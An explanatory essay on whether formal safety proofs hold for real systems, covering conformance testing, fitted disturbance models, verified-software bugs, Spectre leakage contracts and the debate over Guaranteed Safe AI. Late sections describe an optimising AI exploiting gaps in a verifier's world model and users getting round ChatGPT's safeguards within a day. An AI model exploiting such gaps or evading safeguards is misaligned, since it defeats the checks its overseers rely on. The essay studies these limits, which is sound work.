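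One statistical test compares samples from two systems. In this test, a widely used simplified model of a Toyota powertrain did not conform to the full model on how long the engine takes to reach its working mixture of air and fuel. A simplified power-grid model also failed to match its full version on the largest voltage deviation. Both comparisons were between models, so the gap between the full model and the physical system is additional.

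Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that two systems can have similar success rates and still behave completely differently. They run both systems on the same input and require the outputs to stay within a distance ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. A property of one system then carries over to the other with a smaller margin and a larger chance of failure. Suppose the model drone stays at least 0.8 metres from the mast on 97.5% of flights, and the real drone stays within 0.3 metres of the model on 99% of flights. The real drone then stays at least 0.5 metres from the mast on at least 96.5% of flights, because in the worst case the 2.5% and 1% of exceptions fall on different flights and add up to 3.5%.

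This condition can be stricter than necessary. Two identical systems with independent sources of randomness fail it if their runs differ enough, even though every event has the same probability in both.

To estimate ε, Qin and colleagues use *conformal prediction*, which sorts the distances between the runs in each recorded pair and takes one of the largest as ε. With 50 pairs and δ = 5%, ε is the 49th smallest distance. In a test with a simulated vehicle, this gave an ε of 0.78, and 98.7% of 1,000 new pairs stayed within it. With 1,000 recorded pairs, ε fell to 0.72 and the share to 95.6%. A δ of 1% requires at least 99 recorded pairs. For any δ, the new run must come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. An engineer can use the same method to choose a disturbance set that covers a stated share of gusts.

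Qin and colleagues also propose a version that has to hold for the worst input, for cases where somebody might manipulate the inputs. It tests a grid of inputs and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound how much the result can change between them. If the constant is unknown, they estimate it from randomly chosen pairs of inputs. The estimate holds for most pairs, but an attacker will look for inputs where it fails.

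## Fitting a containing model to measurements

The proof that the drone never hits the mast assumed that wind can push it at most 1 metre in a second, a limit the engineer chose herself. She could instead derive the limit from recorded flights using *reachset-conformant identification*, a family of methods that fit a model to measurements. Given a model and some recorded runs, these methods find the smallest disturbance set for which the model's reachable sets enclose every recording.

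### From recordings to a disturbance set

In the procedure that Lützow and colleagues describe, the engineer begins with an ordinary deterministic model, which predicts a single course of events. She can derive it from physics or fit it to a separate set of data by standard methods. Next she adds disturbance terms where the model may be wrong, such as a wind term in the equation for the drone's position or an error term in the equation for its sensor. A program then chooses how large each term may get by solving this problem:

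minimise Σₘ Σₖ size(Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾), subject to yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ ∈ Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ for every run m and time step k.

Here yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the measurement at step k of run m, and Yₖ⁽ᵐ⁾ is the model's reachable set at that step for the same start and inputs. The constraint makes the model contain all the recordings. The objective keeps the sets small because, as Althoff points out, adding a great deal of nondeterminism can make a model conformant but useless for verification.

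Suppose the engineer records one flight. The drone starts at its hover point and is 0.6 metres towards the mast after one second, 1.1 metres after two and 0.9 after three. If the wind can push it up to α metres each second, the model drone can be at most α metres from the hover point after one second, 1.5α after two and 1.75α after three. The smallest α that allows all three measurements is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73.

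The real wind pushed harder than the fitted limit of 0.73 metres. After the controller had halved the drone's distance to 0.3 metres, the second push took it to 1.1 metres, so that push was 0.8 metres. A limit of 0.73 still satisfies the constraint because the model can also reach 1.1 metres with two pushes of 0.73. But a flight that opens with a push of 0.8 metres will leave the fitted set within a second. The drone's position is its whole state in this model, so the engineer can require the model to reproduce each measured step, which gives an α of 0.8. In their pendulum paper, Lützow and colleagues use the same method for reachset conformance, trace conformance and simulation, changing only the constraints.

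When there are many runs and several disturbance terms, a *linear program* can find the smallest α. Computers solve this kind of optimisation problem quickly, even with thousands of unknowns. The drone's position after three seconds is w₂ + w₁/2 + w₀/4. For each run, the program must find pushes w₀, w₁ and w₂ that lie between −α and α and give the measured position, and both conditions are linear. The program minimises the width of the reachable set, and this objective is linear too because the width is proportional to α. In systems with several variables, the disturbance set is a zonotope and the program scales its generators.

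The engineer can put the disturbance terms in the wrong places. In the pendulum example, if the equation for the angle contains no disturbance, no set is large enough to reproduce a measured step that violates that equation, and the linear program has no solution. She then knows that something is missing, but she gets no such warning when the program attributes an error to the wrong term. Because the objective measures the size of the reachable sets, a disturbance that accumulates over time increases it more than sensor error, which doesn't accumulate. The program therefore tends to attribute deviations to sensor error.

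*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) extends the method to models with unknown parameters and to models that a program builds entirely from data. No algorithm reliably finds the best equations in these cases. But the last step always holds the equations fixed and fits the disturbance sizes, so poor equations make the sets wider, and the sets still enclose the recordings.

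They also state that safety carries over only if the verification uses the same reachability algorithm as the fitting, or a more conservative one. For most nonlinear models, the fitting program can only compare the measurements with an outer bound on the reachable set, and a measurement may lie inside that bound but outside the exact set. If a more precise tool is later used to verify the same model, its sets may leave out some of the measurements. In the pendulum paper, Lützow and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the model's linearisation error to its disturbances, so that even the exact reachable set encloses the measurements.

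Sensor error makes some readings inconclusive. Suppose the model drone can be at most 1.1 metres from the hover point and the position sensor may be wrong by 0.1 metres. A reading between 1.0 and 1.2 metres then does not show whether the real drone stayed within the model's limit. For example, a reading of 1.15 could come from a drone at 1.05. Smoothing the measurements also limits what a guarantee covers. Lützow and colleagues smoothed the recorded angles, velocities and torques of an industrial robot before applying their method, so their guarantee applies to the smoothed signals and does not cover jolts that the smoothing removed.

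### What a finite number of runs can show

In 2022, Roehm and colleagues fitted a model to driving data from a real automated vehicle. They used Bayesian optimisation, which tries bounds on the model's nondeterminism, fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to choose the next bounds to try. Unlike linear programming, this method needs no special knowledge of the system's structure, even for models that switch between several sets of equations. They describe their work as the first to show reachset conformance for a real autonomous vehicle and report that the fitted model is precise enough to use for verification.

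Measurements can refute a real machine's conformance to a model but never prove it, so "show" overstates the result. For the vehicle, the researchers chose the model's bounds to fit the recordings, and no recorded measurement refuted the model.

Fitting also works against caution. Roehm and colleagues call a model optimal if it has just enough nondeterminism to be conformant, and the linear program has the same aim. The most extreme recordings then lie on the edge of the fitted sets, so a slightly more extreme run falls outside. Lützow and colleagues give a bound on how often this happens. If a program fits d disturbance sizes to n runs, the expected probability that the whole of a new run stays inside the model's reachable sets is at least

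1 − d/(n + 1).

With one disturbance size α, if the n recorded flights and one new flight all arise in the same way, each is equally likely to need the largest α. The new flight falls outside the fitted set only if it is the one that does, so the chance of this is at most 1/(n + 1). When d sizes are fitted to all n + 1 flights together, there are at most d flights whose removal would change the solution. A new flight falls outside the set fitted to the others only if it is one of these, so the chance is at most d/(n + 1).

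For ten disturbance sizes, 99% coverage takes 999 runs, and 99.9999% takes about 10 million. At fifty flights a day, the engineer can record 999 runs in three weeks, but 10 million would take almost 550 years. At that rate, 99% coverage is not much use either, since it allows an average of one flight every two days to fall outside the model, and so outside the proof.

The bound is an average over all the data sets she might have collected, and an unlucky one gives less coverage. The pendulum paper therefore adds a stricter version with a stated confidence. The pendulum model has five disturbance sizes, so 500 runs give an expected coverage of at least 99%. With the same 500 runs, the stricter version guarantees only 95% coverage, with a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the coverage to 98% at that confidence takes about 1,160 runs. In 2,400 simulated fits, each using between 50 and 200 runs,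 coverage fell below the level guaranteed at 99% confidence only five times, when up to 24 would have been acceptable. The simulation drew old and new runs from the same distribution, so it confirms the mathematics but does not test whether real runs meet that assumption.

The bound depends on the number of fitted sizes, not the number of state variables. For the industrial robot, giving every input its own disturbance would have required at least 24 sizes, so some were tied together, leaving seven to fit for reachset and trace conformance. A long recording doesn't help much, because a hundred measurements from one flight depend on each other and count as one run. The bound also covers only runs as long as the recorded ones. If the engineer recorded three seconds per flight, it doesn't cover the fourth second, and it does not support an unlimited-time argument like the one for the drone's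 interval [−2, 2].

The bound also requires the new run to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, which means that no ordering of the n + 1 runs is more likely than any other. In practice, the new run has to arise in the same way as the recorded ones. If an engineer flies tests only on days when the drone seems safe to fly, the bound applies only to such days. If she designs especially harsh tests, the bound applies to future runs with the same harsh design, not to ordinary operation. Exchangeability also fails if someone uses the fitted model to design a new controller, because that controller may take the drone to speeds and positions that the old one avoided. Collecting more runs with the old controller would not fix this.

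### Eight runs on a brake bench

Lützow and colleagues tried the method on a car's front brake, with a disc, pads and a hydraulic unit on a test bench. A computer sends a target pressure to the hydraulic unit, which supplies it 0.14 seconds later. The braking torque is the pressure times the friction coefficient times two known dimensions. The friction coefficient is hard to model because it changes with temperature, wear and dirt.

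They recorded eight runs, each covering 1.5 seconds of a single hard braking from 100 km/h, after conditioning the brake with a run-in of 20 brakings. The runs differed in the temperature and surface of the disc. They sprayed water on the brake during the run-in for one run and during the recorded braking for another. For a third, they wetted the disc and stored it for several days until it corroded.

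A single deterministic model fitted to six runs together had a mean-square pressure error about 8 to 17 times as large as models fitted to one run each. Conventional practice would therefore need a separate model for each condition, and even a coarse division of temperatures and surfaces gives 96 combinations. The researchers instead added a disturbance to each of the six fitted parameters and found the smallest disturbance sizes that made the model contain the six runs. The model's reachable sets also enclosed the two runs they had kept back for checking.

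This is weak evidence of coverage. For six disturbance sizes and six runs, the formula gives 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Even that is generous, because the method calls for separate data to fit the deterministic model, and Lützow and colleagues used the same six runs. The two held-out runs were also easy, with a dry disc at a moderate starting temperature, while the wet and corroded runs were among the six used for fitting. They write that eight runs are enough to demonstrate the workflow, but that a useful guarantee would need considerably more, over a broader range of conditions and with varying inputs. Every recorded braking used the same requested pressure of 54 bar, so the bound does not extend to gentler braking.

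With this objective, the fitted sizes allow for errors in the response to a pressure request and in the two measured signals, but not in the starting friction or in how friction changes over time. Every variation in friction therefore counts as error in the torque reading. This is enough to enclose the data over 1.5 seconds, but in a longer braking, where friction drifts steadily as the disc heats up, the real torque could leave the model's sets.

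The authors also say that a single model covers hardware variants such as different calipers, because the engineer can replace a fixed dimension with a range. The bench runs did not test this, since they all used one disc and one set of pads.

Later they doubled a gain in the software that controls the pressure and recorded a ninth run. The pressure now rose faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds it partly left the old model's reachable sets. A proof based on the old model would not have covered that stretch. They updated the model with another linear program, which had to enclose the new run while keeping at least 99% of each old disturbance size. Two of the sizes grew, from 1.30 to 1.71 and from 0.27 to 0.73. Updating is much quicker than starting again, but the updated model encloses the new run because the program forced it to, and one run is little evidence about the next. For assessing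 a change before any new data exist, Lützow and colleagues suggest enlarging the old set by judgement, and they state that the result has no statistical guarantee.

### Joining models of parts

A manufacturer often buys the hydraulic unit from a supplier who will not disclose how it works. To imitate this, researchers trained a neural network with 16 hidden neurons to predict the next pressure from the last ten measured pressures and the last ten requests. They then added a disturbance to the constant term of each neuron and to the output, and fitted the sizes of these disturbances so that the reachable sets enclosed all eight pressure recordings. The resulting model contains the data that the network alone only approximated, but its reachable sets are wider than the physical model's.

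They also fitted a friction model that predicts torque from measured pressure, then connected the two models. The combined model predicts torque from the requested pressure. It needs no further fitting because of a theorem that if each part's model is reachset-conformant to the real part, then the connected model is reachset-conformant to the connected system. The theorem covers series, parallel and feedback connections, and hence any system built from them.

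For parts in series, we can prove containment one part at a time, in the order the signal passes through them. The hydraulic model's set contains every pressure that the real unit can produce. The friction model then receives a set of pressures that includes the real one, and for that pressure its set contains the real torque. Adding more pressures to the input can only enlarge the output set, so it still contains the real torque. In a feedback loop, a part's output affects its own later input, so the input at each step must depend only on earlier outputs, and we prove containment one step at a time. An engineer who does not know exactly how two parts are connected can over-approximate the connection as well.

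The coverage bounds also combine. The connected model can miss a run only if the model of some part misses it, so its chance of a miss is at most the sum of the parts' chances. With the same number of runs for each part, adding the parts' bounds gives the same bound as one large model with the same total number of disturbance sizes. The network has 18 sizes and the friction model has 3, so eight runs give no guarantee, and 99% coverage would take 2,099 runs.

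Testing parts separately saves a lot of work. If a system has five parts and each comes in four versions, a manufacturer has to fit 20 part models instead of modeling 1,024 complete systems. Different teams can also work from different data. Dalrymple thinks this sort of framework, for building world models out of parts, is the harder problem. The combined model is less precise, because the part models ignore any link between the errors of different parts. The combined brake model gave wider torque sets than either the physical model or the friction model fed with measured pressures.

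The theorem depends mainly on two assumptions. First, the runs used to fit each part must be exchangeable with what the part experiences inside the complete system, so a supplier who tests a hydraulic unit alone has to send it the kind of requests that the car will send. Second, the real system must be connected as in the diagram. For example, if a hot disc warms the brake fluid and slows the pressure response, but the diagram has no link from the disc back to the hydraulic unit, the combined model will miss the effect even if both part models are correct for the inputs they cover.

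### Cameras

Brake friction enters the equations as one number within a plausible range, but a camera image in a lane-keeping car consists of almost 400,000 numbers, which depend on the light, the road surface and the paint. A neural network uses them to estimate the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane. No physical law limits the network's error in conditions such as low sun.

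In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues proposed replacing the camera and the network in the proof with a simple set-valued function M. For each true position of the car, M gives a set of estimates that the network might return. If these sets contained every estimate the real network could produce in any light, a proof using M would also hold for the real car. They consider it infeasible to prove that the sets contain every such estimate, because that is at least as hard as verifying the network and nobody can write down how images depend on the world.

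They build M from data and from the safety requirement. They divide the car's possible states into parts and, in each part, use images with known true positions to fit a linear formula for the centre of the set of reports that M allows. This makes M reproduce the network's typical bias. They then work backwards from the controller's code to find the largest set around that centre for which the car stays in its lane. Suppose the car is 0.3 metres left of centre, the network typically reports 0.35, and the controller keeps the car in its lane for any report from 0.1 to 0.6. M then allows any report in that range.

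Unlike the brake engineers, who forced their model to contain the data and could check safety afterwards, Hsieh and colleagues force the model to be safe and then measure how often it contains the network's output. They call this frequency *precision*, so a high value means few misses, not a tight model. They tested a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of maize in simulation. In some parts of the state space, they found a precision above 90% with a probability of at least 0.9. Precision was poor in some of the safest states, such as when the car is in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead, where they argue that assurance matters less.

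They conclude that the whole system is safe in the parts with high precision, because M is likely to be an exact abstraction there. A precision of 90% doesn't support that, because it allows one estimate in ten to fall outside M. For a camera taking ten pictures a second, that could mean one each second. The car may well stay safe after a single bad estimate, but the proof doesn't cover it. More images would make the 90% figure more certain but not higher, and the images came from a simulator, so the figure doesn't account for differences between the simulator and real roads. The method is more convincing as a way to find where perception fails. An engineer can vary the lighting or the number of lanes, see where precision drops, and restrict the car to conditions where it stays high.

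### Learned world models

Developers can model a car's surroundings without writing equations, by training a large neural network on recordings to generate what happens next, as video or as a sequence of symbols. Some researchers call such a model *sound* if it generates only sequences that could really occur. If R is the set of real behaviours and M is the set the model can generate, this soundness means M ⊆ R, whereas a safety proof needs the reverse, R ⊆ M.

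A model that generated only the barrier closings recorded on mild days would be sound in the sense that M ⊆ R, but it would lead to the same accident as the engineer's range of 1 to 3 seconds. This property is useful to a tester looking for faults, because any collision she finds in such a model can really happen.

Standard training does not aim for containment either. It scores a model by the probability it gives to the recorded sequences, so an event absent from the recordings contributes nothing to the score. A language model gives every possible next word a probability above zero, so its possible outputs include all sequences of words and containment holds automatically. But containment also holds automatically for a barrier model that allows any closing time, and no safety proof succeeds in such a model.

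To get something useful, the engineer has to decide which sequences are too improbable to count. She could set the cutoff at the lowest probability that the model assigns to any of n recorded sequences held out from training. The cutoff is a single fitted number, so by the same argument as for the drone's α, a new exchangeable sequence stays above it with probability at least 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is 99.9% for 999 recordings.

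She would then have to prove the requirement for every sequence above the cutoff. A program can enclose all possible outputs of the brake's network, which has 16 hidden neurons, in a zonotope at each step. But a generative model with billions of weights is far larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition, and the set of sequences above a cutoff has no simple shape. She can draw samples from the model, which may turn up a violation but cannot rule one out.

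## Why containment is hard to confirm in an open environment

Containment is a claim about every behaviour of the real system, including future ones, so no number of observations can prove it, though a single counterexample can refute it. The coverage bound for fitted models does not solve this, because it assumes that new runs arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

Containment is hardest to confirm in an *open environment*, where nobody can list all the relevant variables and events in advance. The level crossing is nearly closed when the question is how long a motor takes to lower an arm, but open when the question is whether anyone will get hurt there, because that depends on drivers, cattle, cable thieves and the vehicles people will be riding in ten years' time.

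### Three ways to lose containment

A model can fail to contain the real system because a bound is too narrow, a variable is missing, or the engineer has paired a real state with the wrong model state. Some of these failures are easier for her to notice than others.

The model assumes that wind can push the drone at most 1 metre. That limit is too narrow if a gust can push the drone 1.3 metres. The engineer is already measuring the wind's effect, so a strong enough gust shows up in her records as a value above the limit, and she can then widen it.

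Suppose the railway strings a thin steel wire from the mast to the ground. The drone's model includes its position and the wind, but no wires. Every flight fits the model until one reaches the wire, and the flight log has no column for wires. Neither more flights along the old route nor a better fit to the log will reveal the wire, so someone has to think of the possibility.

A wrong pairing is harder still to notice. The crossing's controller learns that the arm is down from a switch at the pivot. If a lorry has broken off the arm, the pivot still turns and closes the switch. The controller records "down" after 3 seconds, within the range of 1 to 6, while the road is open. The log agrees with the model, and only a camera or a person at the crossing would show that the arm is missing.

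Statistical methods help mainly with bounds. They estimate how far the recorded variables can stray, but assume that these are the right variables and that the records describe the real state.

### Sixteen bugs around verified code

Such failures have been documented in software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep them consistent. These protocols are easy to get wrong.

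The researchers found 16 bugs through code review and testing, but none in the protocols, despite more than eight months of looking there. Unverified systems, even mature ones, have many protocol bugs. Two of the 16 bugs were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The other 11 involved the *shim layer*, a thin layer of mostly unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs' assumptions about what this layer does are a small world model.

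All three ways of losing containment appear among the 11:

- A Verdi server set aside too small a buffer for incoming messages. When a server had been offline for about 200 requests, the others sent it everything it had missed in one packet, which overflowed the buffer and crashed it.
- Chapar's algorithms assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one.
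- When a Verdi server restarted after a crash, it tried to open a saved snapshot of its data. If the operating system returned a temporary error, such as too many open files, the server concluded that no snapshot existed. It could then answer requests as if nothing had happened before the crash.

The last of these is a wrong pairing, in which the server mistook a file that existed but temporarily wouldn't open for a missing file. Another bug was in code the developers generated from the verified program. A function crashed when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not account for the memory used by the function's nested calls.

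One of the specification bugs shows how a proof can succeed without covering what users expect. A client may resend a request if it suspects that the first was lost, and users expect the system to carry it out only once. IronFleet met this expectation, but its specification did not require it. The researchers disabled this feature by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers answered that they knew of the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property.

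The study is also encouraging for verification, because the bugs were at the interface between verified and unverified parts, typically a few hundred lines of code, and a set of tests aimed at those parts detects 13 of the 16. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim-layer bugs. The sample is small, though, and all three systems were research prototypes. Their environment was also unusually well documented. It is easy to look up that this kind of network may duplicate packets, but no manual lists what drivers may do at a crossing.

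### Speculative execution

Processor makers know far more about their processors than anyone knows about a road, yet the models behind many security proofs left out something that most modern processors do.

A program's running time can reveal secrets. For example, reading from memory is much faster if the data is already in the *cache*, a small store of recently used data, so an attacker who times the reads can learn which addresses a program has used. The official description of a processor's instructions gives their results but leaves out such effects, so cryptographic programmers worked with an extra model of what an attacker can observe. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives the model's rules: a secret must not affect which instructions run, which addresses the program reads or writes, or the inputs of any instruction whose duration depends on them.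 A program that followed these rules was considered safe against timing attacks, and tools such as CT-Verif could check compliance automatically.

The model left out *speculative execution*. When a processor reaches a check whose result is not ready, it guesses the result and carries on. Suppose a program checks that a requested position lies within a list before reading it, then uses the value it finds as the address of a second read. An attacker requests a position beyond the end of the list. The processor guesses that the check will pass, reads a secret stored there, and uses it as the address of the second read. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, so under the rules of the program neither read happened. But the second read has already changed the cache, and by timing later reads, the attacker can work out the address and so the secret.

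*Spectre Attacks* (2018) described practical attacks of this kind on Intel, AMD and ARM processors used in billions of devices. The paper lists defences whose assumptions speculative execution violates, including process separation by the operating system, static analysis, and existing countermeasures to timing attacks. In *Spectre is here to stay* (2019), Mcilroy, Sevcik and Tebbi drew on their work on Chrome's JavaScript engine and found that untrusted code could read all the memory in its address space. They concluded that no programming language could keep data confidential on that hardware through its own rules alone. The reasoning in the earlier proofs was correct, but they modelled a processor without speculative execution.

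Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020) then widened the model in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* by defining a *leakage contract*, which states for each program what an attacker may learn when it runs. A processor satisfies the contract if any two runs of a program that look the same according to the contract also look the same to the attacker.

This condition carries secrecy from the contract to the processor because it compares pairs of runs. Containment of single behaviours is not enough, as the cash train example showed. If the programmer has proved that two runs differing only in a secret look the same under the contract, and the processor satisfies the contract, then the attacker sees no difference between the runs.

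A cautious contract allows more leakage than occurs. Reineke's example is a processor that takes 32 cycles for a division, or 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract under which every division reveals its divisor is sound, although the attacker can learn only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. A contract under which only the number being divided leaks is unsound, because dividing 0 by 0 and dividing 0 by 42 look the same under the contract but take 1 and 32 cycles, respectively.

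The contract that matched the old rules covered only the instructions that a program executes. Guarnieri and colleagues showed that a simple processor without speculation satisfies it and that modern ones do not. Their wider contract also includes the addresses that a processor accesses after a wrong prediction, and they proved that their mathematical models of speculating processors satisfy it. Programmers have more to prove under the wider contract, because code that was safe under the old one may not be safe under the new one.

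### Testing real processors against the wider models

Proving that a model of a processor satisfies a contract does not show that a real chip does. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that searches a chip for violations without knowledge of its design. The tool generates random short programs and runs each on many inputs. If two inputs look the same according to the contract but leave different traces in the chip's cache, the tool has found a leak that the contract does not allow.

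They tested Intel processors against increasingly permissive contracts. With a contract that allowed no leaks through speculation, the tool took only a few minutes to find the branch-guessing attack described above. They then allowed that leak, switched off one of the chip's patches, and found a leak through wrongly guessed memory addresses. When they allowed both leaks, they found a variant nobody had reported. Some recently proposed defences assumed that a write to memory does not affect the cache until the processor has committed to it, and the tool showed that this was false on one of the chips.

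Later searches found more leaks. Oleksenko, Guarnieri and colleagues (2023), in *Hide and Seek with Spectres*, made testing up to a hundred times faster and discovered two new kinds of leak, affecting string comparison and division. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, tested whether six Intel and AMD processors keep programs and virtual machines isolated from one another. In 88 machine-days they found four new leaks, including one that exposed cached memory from one virtual machine to another. Only two of the violations their tool reported during the campaign were false.

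According to Reineke, researchers have verified leakage contracts for a handful of small processors with public designs, but commercial designs are secret and probably too complex for even their makers to verify with current methods. For the processors most people use, the evidence for containment therefore comes from testing, and Revizor's developers point out that nobody can measure how much of a closed chip's behaviour the tests have covered.

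Explicit contracts have still helped. Because the contract is precise, a tester can refute it, and programmers learn from each refutation which assumption to drop. But it took a published attack to show that the model needed to include speculative execution.

### What an optimiser does with a gap

Suppose the railway's pilots have always flown west of the mast by habit, and the wire is on the east side. The railway now gives the job to a program. A verifier removes every route that could hit the mast, and the program picks the shortest of the 1,000 that remain. One of them runs into the wire. A program that chose at random would take that route one time in a thousand, but this program takes it every time if it is the shortest.

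The chance of an accident depends less on how much the model omits than on whether the omissions make bad options look good. An optimiser is more dangerous than a random choice only if they tend to do so. There are two reasons to expect this. Precautions usually take time or money, so a model that omits the hazard makes the careless option look faster or cheaper. People also tend to avoid dangerous places, which a planner would treat as unused space if its model omitted the danger.

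The verifier can't help, because it removes only the dangers that the model contains. The rule of thumb that a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ also needs care, because the ε that the engineer estimated from the pilots' flights doesn't apply to a program that chooses its own routes.

There is little direct evidence for this effect in verified systems. Badings and colleagues saw a mild form of it in their controllers that relied on single estimated probabilities. The processor tests show that gaps can be easy to find. Revizor took under two hours on average to find several known types of leak, using random programs on an ordinary desktop computer. Oleksenko and colleagues explain that a leak appears in many programs and the search needs to find only one of them. But Revizor was searching for violations, while a route planner would encounter one only if that led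 to a better-scoring route.

Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce the pressure by requiring a safety specification that can be fully satisfied, so that the system gains nothing by going further. The railway could apply the same idea to the task by accepting any route under five minutes. If 400 routes qualify and the program picks one at random, it hits the wire one time in 400 instead of every time. But the railway has to give up the shortest route, and its competitors may not do the same.

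An AI system also changes its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, so developers should assume that data collected beforehand will stop being representative. Suppose a program at the crossing shortens the hold, so trains arrive sooner after the order to close. Drivers who have learnt that the arm takes about 3 seconds may start to race it. The engineer's old recordings contain no such drivers, and she cannot record them before she installs the program.

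Some people around a system will also try to defeat it. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They use this to argue against relying on tests. The argument applies equally to a world model fitted to tests, since a set of user behaviours based on those months of evaluation would have left out what users did on the first day.

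### Whether the problem has only moved

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used Python testing tool, says of the world model that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because the developer now has to convince him that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather the developer spent the time listing the threats they are worried about and explaining why each would or would not be a problem.

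Andrew Dickson makes the case at length in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024). Engineers verified that the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults, he notes, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80%. His other main example is self-driving cars, whose developers have strong financial reasons to prove that the cars won't crash, yet no such proof exists.

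Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every method for making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. The two records only partly support this. The old rules for cryptographic software were explicit, so researchers could identify exactly how speculative execution broke them. But nobody working on Verdi wrote down the assumption that a recovering server would never be 500,000 requests behind. A model makes explicit only the assumptions its builders thought of, and the rest stay as hidden as they would be in a test report.

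Moving the problem into the assumptions is worthwhile if they are smaller and easier to test than the system itself. For the distributed systems, the assumptions concerned a few hundred lines of interface code, compared with tens of thousands of lines of verified code and proof. For the barrier, they concern one range of closing times. For a chatbot, they would have to cover everyone who might read its answers and what they might do next, which is far more complicated than the chatbot.

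Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires the world to be predictable enough to model. This doesn't follow, because a dangerous system needs to predict the course of only one plan, while a verifier has to bound the results of every plan the system might choose. A system can also cause serious harm by accident, without predicting anything.

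Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies to another part of Dickson's argument, that physical systems allow only rough estimates and never guarantees. Ammann calls this a false choice because one can also prove an upper limit on a probability, such as a 1% limit on the chance that a component overheats. A machine can meet that limit more easily than it can meet a guarantee of never overheating, but the model must be just as complete, because a missing cause of overheating would invalidate either proof.

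Dickson raises a further difficulty that over-approximation does not address. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesiser is correct, the user has to know that her machine matches the one in the proof, with the same wiring and no manufacturing defects. Containment has to be established for each individual machine, so he expects such proofs would need intensive and continuous inspections to be meaningful.

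### Making the claim smaller

An engineer can prove a weaker claim instead of modelling more of the world. DNA synthesis shows how much difference this makes. In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that synthesisers should come with proofs of safety. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both take this to mean proving that a given sequence will not harm people, which they consider hopeless. Dickson notes that in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds adds that biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

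Over-approximation doesn't require an exact simulation. A cautious model could treat every sequence as harmful unless someone has shown it to be harmless, but then the machine would refuse nearly all new research. A version of Dickson's conclusion therefore still holds, because a usable cautious model has to identify most harmless sequences as harmless, and that takes the biology he says is missing.

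One reader of Dickson's post replied that the proposal is narrower and covers machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Experts would supply a list of sequences, and the machine must never output anything on the list or sufficiently similar to it. This requirement concerns only the machine's inputs and outputs, so it needs no model of the human body, but it does not rule out dangerous sequences that are missing from the list.

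In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) uses information theory to argue that such gaps are unavoidable because any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" is necessarily incomplete. His argument concerns the specification, so it would apply even if the world model were perfect. Cautious specifications are still possible in some cases. For example, a rule against exceeding 60 degrees can prevent burns without defining injury. It is harder to write such a rule for advice from a chatbot, where no simple rule covers all the harm without also forbidding most of what people want.

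Young also argues from computational complexity. *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification* (2025) proves that a simplified version of checking rules whose terms have several possible meanings is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This objection is weaker than the one about incompleteness, because a hard general problem can have manageable special cases. For example, proving programs free of errors is undecidable in general, yet Astrée analysed large aircraft programs without a false alarm.

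Another way to narrow the claim is to restrict where the system operates. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate models by hand for surroundings they know or control, as with aircraft controllers. Chip makers have tried something similar with timing. ARM and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, so a cryptographic program can use only those instructions. But Reineke points out that the official descriptions do not rule out timing variations due to speculation. It is still an open question how to state the guarantee as a leakage contract.

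Restricting the domain also means having to confirm that the system is inside it. A drone allowed to fly only in light wind needs a working wind gauge, and if the gauge is broken, real states can again be paired with the wrong model states. For a general-purpose assistant, the restriction would rule out most of what people want it for.

Physical barriers rest on fewer assumptions. The railway could tie the drone to the ground 12 metres from the mast with a 10-metre line. The drone then can't come within 2 metres of the mast, whatever the wind or the software does. The safety argument now depends on the line and anchor rather than on gusts, and a technician can test both at ten times the expected load. However, the drone would be less useful because it could climb only about 3 metres at its hover point, and the argument still fails if somebody moves the anchor.

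Young proposes physically enforced limits that do not depend on the state of any software. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest similar limits for AI hardware, such as chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. Physical law is a good basis for limits on position, energy or computing time. It is much less help with harm that comes from information, because physically identical sentences can inform one reader and mislead another.

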